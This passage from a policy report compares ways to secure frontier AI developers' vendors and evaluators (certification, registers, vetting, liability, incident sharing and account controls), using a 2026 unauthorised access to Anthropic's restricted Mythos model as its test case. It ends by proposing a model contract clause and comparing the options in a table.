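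By then the department was already preparing outside checks. It had established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, in response to the 2019 report, to verify that companies followed the existing rules. At the second of its three levels, companies that handle defence-related information would need an outside assessment every three years. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) added the scheme to defence contracts, starting with self-assessments in November 2025.

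The department estimated that a first outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, of which about $31,000 would go to the assessor. That estimate assumes the company already meets the 110 requirements, as its contracts have long required. The Small Business Administration put the total, including repairs, at up to $594,000. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that one five-person company was quoted just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per employee.

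Assessors were also scarce. Smith (2026), in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*, gives about 80,000 contractors needing the middle level and 92 authorised assessment bodies. With one assessment per contractor every three years, each body would have to complete

80,000 ÷ 3 ÷ 92 ≈ 290 assessments a year

which is more than one every working day. By May 2026 there were 103 bodies, but a consultant quoted by Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, estimated that only about 1% of the companies that needed the certificate had one.

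On 13 July 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, suspended the outside assessments, four months before they were due to start. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited "prohibitive compliance costs" in an announcement. Over half of about 1,100 industry responses supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The respondents, however, would have had to pay those costs. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a task force had outlined reforms. The contract clause and the self-assessments remain in force.

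#### What would carry over to AI developers

Congress has already pointed the Pentagon towards this model, since the AI security framework in section 1513 of the defence act is supposed to extend the existing certification scheme. The shortage of assessors should matter less for frontier developers, because they have far fewer suppliers than the Pentagon.

The cost would also be manageable if the developer paid it. Suppose a developer with revenue of $20 billion has 50 suppliers whose staff use its restricted models. Certifying all of them would cost

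50 × $102,000 = $5.1 million

or $29.7 million at the Small Business Administration's upper figure. That is between 0.03% and 0.15% of the developer's revenue. The same certificate could consume most of a small evaluator's yearly budget, so a law that requires it should make the developer pay.

In defence contracting, such rules have also spread too far. CSIS reports that large contractors have imposed the middle level on small suppliers whose work doesn't currently require protected information, partly as a precaution. Witnesses at a House hearing in November complained that inconsistent labels force companies to secure whole packages of data when only a small part needs protection. A developer should therefore have to name the models and files that a rule covers. If it marks everything as restricted, even a firm that translates the developer's advertisements could need an audit.

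In the Mythos case, a vendor that complied with NIST SP 800-171 would probably have blocked the group if the vendor's own software controlled which models the contractor could open, because the standard requires least privilege. If Anthropic's software controlled this, a clause that binds only the vendor would have changed nothing. The 72-hour rule wouldn't have revealed the access, because there is no sign that the vendor had discovered it. The 90-day rule might have helped afterwards by preserving records of who used the model.

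### Registers and direct supervision in European finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025, starts from the problem that a bank can't supervise suppliers it doesn't know about.

Each firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, including the important subcontractors behind any service that supports a critical function. The law also sets terms for these contracts, including that every supplier must help the firm during an incident that involves its service. Contracts for critical functions must also give the firm and its regulator rights to inspect the supplier, and include a plan for leaving it.

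DORA also has European authorities directly supervise suppliers on which much of the financial system depends, which they identify from the registers. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. The supervisors can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The maximum total is about 0.5% of a year's turnover, which is substantial but not ruinous.

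Early evidence on compliance with DORA is mixed. In a 2024 trial with about 1,000 financial firms, only 6.5% of the registers of suppliers passed all 116 data quality checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. These were practice runs on an unfamiliar form, but they also suggest that many firms couldn't readily produce a clean list of their own suppliers. There is still little evidence that DORA has reduced the number of failures at suppliers.

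A register for frontier AI could be short, listing each outside firm, the models its staff can access, the number of people with accounts, and any subcontractors that supply those people. New York and Illinois could collect much of this through their registration forms. The register would have to stay confidential, since an attacker could use it to pick the weakest firm.

Direct supervision of contractors is a more ambitious idea, and the failures of 2026 are a good argument for it. Four developers used Irregular to test their models, and more than one used Mercor for training data. An authority with several developers' registers would have seen that one mistake at either firm could affect them all. The EU's AI Office currently lacks such powers over suppliers because the AI Act's duties fall on the companies that provide models.

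A register would have helped Anthropic mainly by listing which models its vendor's contractors were supposed to be able to open, since the company presumably already knew that they could reach its systems. Checking that list against what the contractors' accounts actually opened could have exposed the weakness before the launch. An annual form would have done little without this check.

### Personnel vetting in classified work

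Contractors' employees who handle American classified information need a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation. They also need a reason, known as a "need to know", to see the particular information. Their employers must report worrying behaviour and run a programme to detect insider threats. Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records continue after the clearance is granted.

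In early 2025, a top-secret clearance took about eight months on average. A labelling project may last a few weeks, so it would end before most of the workers could start.

Background checks also depend on how well the investigation is done. The Justice Department accused USIS, a company that carried out much of the government's vetting, of submitting at least 665,000 background checks without a proper review between 2008 and 2012. USIS gave up at least $30 million in payments to settle the case in 2015. The company had earlier vetted Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents from the National Security Agency in 2013.

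Even a sound background investigation can miss people like the Mythos group. Jack Teixeira, a young airman with a top-secret clearance, shared classified documents with friends on Discord in 2022 and 2023. He seems to have wanted to impress them more than to help a foreign power. An Air Force inquiry found that colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need but hadn't fully reported it. Checking whether his duties required the documents he opened would have been a better defence than another background check.

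Nothing in the public accounts of the Mythos access suggests that a background check would have flagged the contractor. Collecting information about unreleased AI models is a hobby, and many people who would be good at evaluating models probably share it. Vetting might deter some people or reveal a link to a criminal group, but it probably would not have stopped this leak.

Background checks make more sense for people who could take something irreplaceable. RAND recommends them for all employees from its third security level, and the EU's Code of Practice requires them for contractors who might reach unreleased weights. A law could extend the same checks to anyone with unsupervised use of a helpful-only model. Full clearances for every labeller would be very expensive and catch very few leakers.

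### Making developers answer for their vendors

Policy could instead let the developer choose its own controls and hold it responsible for the result. DORA does this for finance by keeping a bank fully responsible for its legal duties when it hands work to a supplier. Similarly, under EU data-protection law, a firm that processes personal data for a customer and subcontracts the work remains liable to that customer for the subcontractor's failures.

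The False Claims Act lets the US government recover money from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. The Justice Department has used it against defence contractors that billed for work while breaking their contracts' security rules.

Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes the case closest to vendor liability. The aerospace company ILC Dover and an affiliate settled in November 2026. The government alleged, among other things, that they had stored protected documents with a cloud provider without ensuring that it met the required standard. The companies therefore paid partly because of a supplier's weaknesses, even though the government did not allege any specific breach.

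In one smaller settlement, MORSE Corp paid $4.6 million after a whistleblower reported that the company had inflated its security score, according to SecurityWeek. The law can reward whistleblowers with 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In another case, announced by the Justice Department, Aero Turbine and its private equity owner agreed to pay $1.75 million and received credit for cooperating. A frontier developer's investors might watch its suppliers more closely if they too could have to pay.

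The size of the penalty matters. Imagine that tighter limits on contractors' accounts would cost a developer $500,000 a year and cut its yearly chance of a serious leak from 10% to 4%. On money alone, the limits are worth buying if a leak would cost the developer more than

$500,000 ÷ 0.06 ≈ $8.3 million

If only half of all leaks are discovered, the penalty would have to be about $16.7 million. The California, New York and Illinois laws cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. These figures exclude damage to the developer's reputation, which may be larger than any fine but also depends on someone discovering the leak.

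Making developers liable for everything a vendor does could punish a developer that took every reasonable precaution, because a vendor's employee might get around even strong controls. It could also make developers avoid small suppliers, or discourage them from looking for leaks. A better rule would presume that the developer is responsible, but let it reduce the penalty by showing that it had limited access, tested those limits and reported the failure itself. New York would have to reconcile such a rule with its amended law, which gives developers the right to blame someone else for a harm.

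Liability might have prevented the Mythos access by giving Anthropic a stronger reason to check its vendors' permissions. This is more speculative than saying a specific control would have prevented it, because Anthropic already had a strong commercial reason to keep the model restricted, and the permission still allowed access.

### Confidential sharing between developers

After a breach at a shared supplier, every customer should check its own accounts, so someone needs to tell them about the breach. The defence clause allows the department to pass information from an incident report to organisations whose missions it could affect. The department must try to remove details that identify the contractor or reveal its secrets.

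Aviation has the best-known scheme of this kind. Since 1976 NASA has collected more than two million confidential reports of near misses and mistakes from pilots, controllers and others, and has published the lessons without names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. It is hard to prove how many accidents the scheme has prevented, but it collects mistakes that accident investigators would not see.

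AI developers have the beginnings of something similar. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an information-sharing centre for AI security led by the Department of Homeland Security. But sharing under the Forum's agreement is voluntary and vendors are not members, so the agreement would not oblige a vendor like Irregular to warn its other customers.

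Unlike aviation's scheme, a scheme for vendor failures would have to name the vendor, because customers can't act on a warning unless they know whom it concerns. The organisation running it could still withhold the name of the person who reported the problem. Vendors would dislike being named, and some warnings would turn out to be false, so the organisation could give the vendor a day to respond and send the warning only to that vendor's customers.

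Competitors also need legal protection to exchange such information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share details of cyber threats. Congress let it expire in September 2025, then revived it that November for only a few months. A permanent exemption for vendor incidents would be easy to justify if it excluded prices, wages and lists of workers.

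For Mythos, sharing information would have helped only if someone had noticed that the data stolen from Mercor showed how Anthropic assigned addresses to its models, and if Anthropic had changed those addresses before the launch.

### Closing accounts on time

All of these schemes depend on routine work that is easy to neglect, such as removing the accounts of people who leave. Suppose 30 people a year leave a vendor whose staff use a restricted model, and the developer removes old accounts at a review every quarter. Some people leave just after a review and others just before one, so removal comes 45 days late on average:

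30 × 45 = 1,350 account-days a year

An account-day here is one day on which one former worker can still log in. If the developer removes each account within a day of the departure, the total is at most

30 × 1 = 30 account-days

That is a reduction of about 98%, and software can do most of the task. Under the quarterly system, between three and four former workers have a working login at any given time.

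The faster system fails if the vendor forgets to report a departure. Automatic expiry limits how long the account then stays open. If every account expires after 14 days unless a manager renews it, a departed contractor's account stays open for about seven more days on average. That adds up to 210 account-days a year, even if the vendor never reports a departure.

Account-days count a login that reaches ten restricted models the same as a login that reaches one, even though it exposes ten times as much. It is also unclear whether removing the contractor's access promptly would have helped in April, because public reports differ on whether the contractor was still working. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes a current contractor, while Bloomberg's report refers to work the person had done. Limiting which models the account could open would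 have helped in either case.

#### A model contract clause

A developer could adopt the clause below voluntarily, or a regulator could require it for models that a developer has restricted as dangerous. "Worker" includes employees, freelancers and anyone a subcontractor supplies.

1. Named accounts. Each Worker uses a separate account protected by a physical security key. Before the Developer opens an account, the Vendor states the Worker's name, employer and task. Workers may not lend an account or let anyone else use an open session.
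2. Scope and expiry. The Developer's software allows each account to open only the models named in the work order. Accounts expire after 14 days unless a named manager at the Vendor confirms that the Worker still needs access. The Vendor reports a departure or change of task the same day, and the Developer closes the account within one day of the departure or change.
3. Logs. The Developer records who used which model, when, and with what requests. It keeps the records for 12 months and reviews alerts within one working day. Neither party may use them to set pay or measure productivity.
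4. Notice. The Vendor tells the Developer within 24 hours if it suspects that anyone has used an account, model or file without permission, whether or not harm has followed. It preserves the evidence for at least 90 days. Neither party may punish a Worker for reporting a suspicion in good faith.
5. Audit. Twice a year, the Developer compares the list of open accounts with the Vendor's list of current Workers and tries to open models outside each account's scope. An independent auditor may repeat both tests. The Developer pays.
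6. Subcontractors. The Vendor puts this clause, unaltered, into every subcontract that gives a Worker access.

Several parts come from schemes already in use or proposed. The 90 days and the unaltered flow-down to subcontractors come from the defence clause. NIST's catalogue calls for outside providers to report staff departures, and Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts for evaluators. If a future law gave a developer 72 hours from the vendor's discovery, the 24-hour notice would leave it two days to check the facts.

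The second and fifth items would have been the most useful against the Mythos access. The second requires the developer's software to block access to any model that isn't in the work order, even if the worker knows the address. The fifth requires someone to test the same guess that the group tried. If the contractor had been properly assigned to Mythos and had tried to share the login, the physical key would have made that harder, and the logs might have recorded use from an unexpected place. A determined worker could still open a session and let someone else use it.

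### Tight access and outside evaluation

Outside evaluators need deep access to dangerous models, often for a short time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If opening accounts took two days of a five-day test, the evaluators would lose 40% of their time. Requiring clearances or a certificate costing six figures would end most such tests, and the public would know less about these dangerous models.

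Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that giving outsiders no access before release is the safest arrangement for a developer's secrets. It also means that nobody outside can detect a dangerous ability before the public gets the model. A regulator could instead match the security rules to the depth of access:

- For black-box tests, which only question the model, the model clause should be enough.
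- For grey-box tests, the developer could add secure document storage, since evaluators at this level would also receive substantial technical information.
- For white-box tests, background checks and supervised rooms are reasonable, since such evaluations are rarer and can take longer to arrange.

More sophisticated tools could eventually let evaluators study a model's internals without seeing its secrets. Charnock and colleagues mention secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that hide data from its users, but warn that these still require everyone to be online at the same time. Standard terms would help sooner. For example, AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, sets minimum operating conditions so that each evaluator doesn't have to negotiate them from scratch.

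At the November hearing, two executives from small defence suppliers asked for secure online workspaces where suppliers could use sensitive files without the cost of building their own protected systems. A developer could provide and pay for the same kind of workspace for its evaluators. This would also make the developer responsible for the network, which might have prevented the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

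The drawback is that the developer can more easily control an evaluator who works inside its workspace. It could read the logs to learn which tests to prepare for, or let an account expire when the results became embarrassing. For evaluators, the model clause should therefore let only a security team separate from the people who build and sell the model read the logs. It should also require the developer to give written reasons, subject to a quick independent review, if it ends access during an agreed test.

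Independent researchers without a contract need a different policy. In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre proposed that developers promise not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith and report what they find. This promise would suit restricted models poorly because it could encourage people to look for ways to get in. It could still protect someone who discovers unprotected access and reports it without using it further.

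### Surveillance and exclusion of data workers

Security rules can fall hardest on the people with the least power in the supply chain. TIME reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022 took home less than $2 an hour. Workers on such pay can't buy an approved computer or wait weeks without income for a background check. A vendor could also use security as an excuse to record workers' screens all day.

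Vetting would exclude many honest people for each leaker it caught. Assume, as before, that one worker in 1,000 would leak. Suppose a background check catches half of the leakers and wrongly rejects 2% of everyone else:

999 × 0.02 ≈ 20 honest workers rejected for 0.5 leakers caught

The check would flag about 40 honest people for each leaker. The error rates here are invented, but when leakers are rare, even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Errors would also be more common in countries with poor public records, where many labellers live.

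Limits on accounts avoid most of this problem because they apply to everyone and don't require anyone to judge a worker's character. Logging involves surveillance, but a log of requests to one model is much less intrusive than a recording of a worker's screen or room. The ban on using logs to set pay also helps security, because workers who think a log will be used against them have a reason to hide mistakes. A worker who has just lent someone a login is the person best able to report it quickly.

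Where a regulator requires vetting, workers should be paid for the time it takes, told the reasons for any rejection and allowed to challenge it. Developers shouldn't share lists of rejected workers, because one mistaken entry could exclude someone from the whole industry.

### Certificates without substance, and too few vendors

The defence cases show the risk of relying on what suppliers say about their own security. The security score on file for MORSE was wrong. Even now, the median defence contractor considers itself only 70% ready for a certification review, according to a consulting firm's survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive. The firm sells help with compliance, so it benefits from a low figure, but the figure comes from the contractors' own assessments.

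Outside assessors are an improvement, but a certificate that lasts three years can't show what happened last month. Davies made this criticism of CMMC when she asked for a more dynamic scheme. Frequent small tests would be cheaper and more informative. A developer could automatically try every vendor account against every restricted model each night to check whether the access limits work.

Certification can also drive suppliers away. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon paused CMMC after government research suggested it would push many businesses out of the defence market. CSIS says a newcomer may have to pay for its security before it wins any work, which favours companies already in the market. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia, told the House hearing that her industry could lose specialised suppliers, such as heat treaters, if rules are strict.

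The equivalent for AI would be two or three approved evaluators testing every frontier model. They would have the money for excellent security, but a mistake by one would affect several developers at once, as happened at Irregular. They would also depend on a few powerful customers for nearly all their income, which would make it harder to judge those customers independently.

Policy can reduce this risk by making approval cheaper and having several developers accept the same assessment, so that a small vendor pays for it at most once. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already have programmes that can fund defence suppliers' compliance, and CSIS suggests ten-year federal loans. Frontier developers could pay into a similar fund for evaluators, as long as someone else decided who received the money.

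Customers may keep enforcing strict rules after the government relaxes them. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey in which only 23.3% of large contractors said they were relaxing the outside-assessment requirement for subcontractors after the Pentagon's pause. Redspin, the company behind the survey, sells assessments. If the figure is roughly right, a regulator that sets an excessive standard for AI suppliers may find it hard to undo.

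### The options compared

The judgements in the table depend on the April press reports being broadly correct. Software-enforced limits on each account would have been the most likely to stop the group, and they cost less than most alternatives.

| Option | Prevented the Mythos access? | Shortened it? | Revealed it sooner? | Evidence on cost or compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-down clause with certification | Possibly, if the vendor's systems decided which models opened | Perhaps, if the vendor reviewed its logs | Only if the vendor had noticed | About $102,000 for a small firm's first assessment; all ten contractors reviewed in 2022 broke the rules |
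| Supplier register and supervision | Possibly, if someone tested the accounts against the register | Unlikely | Unlikely | 6.5% of trial registers passed every check |
| Personnel vetting | Probably not | No | Only if a colleague had reported the contractor | About eight months for a top-secret clearance |
| Developer liability for vendors | Possibly, by making tighter limits worth the cost | Possibly, by rewarding closer monitoring | Uncertain, since it can also discourage a search | Defence settlements of $1.75 million to $13 million |
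| Confidential incident sharing | Only if a warning had led Anthropic to change its addresses | Unlikely | No, though it could have warned other developers afterwards | More than two million reports to NASA's aviation scheme |
| Model contract clause | Probably, if the contractor had no assignment to Mythos; otherwise less likely | Probably, through log reviews and expiry | Possibly, through the vendor's 24-hour notice | No record yet; cuts 1,350 account-days to at most 30 in the example |
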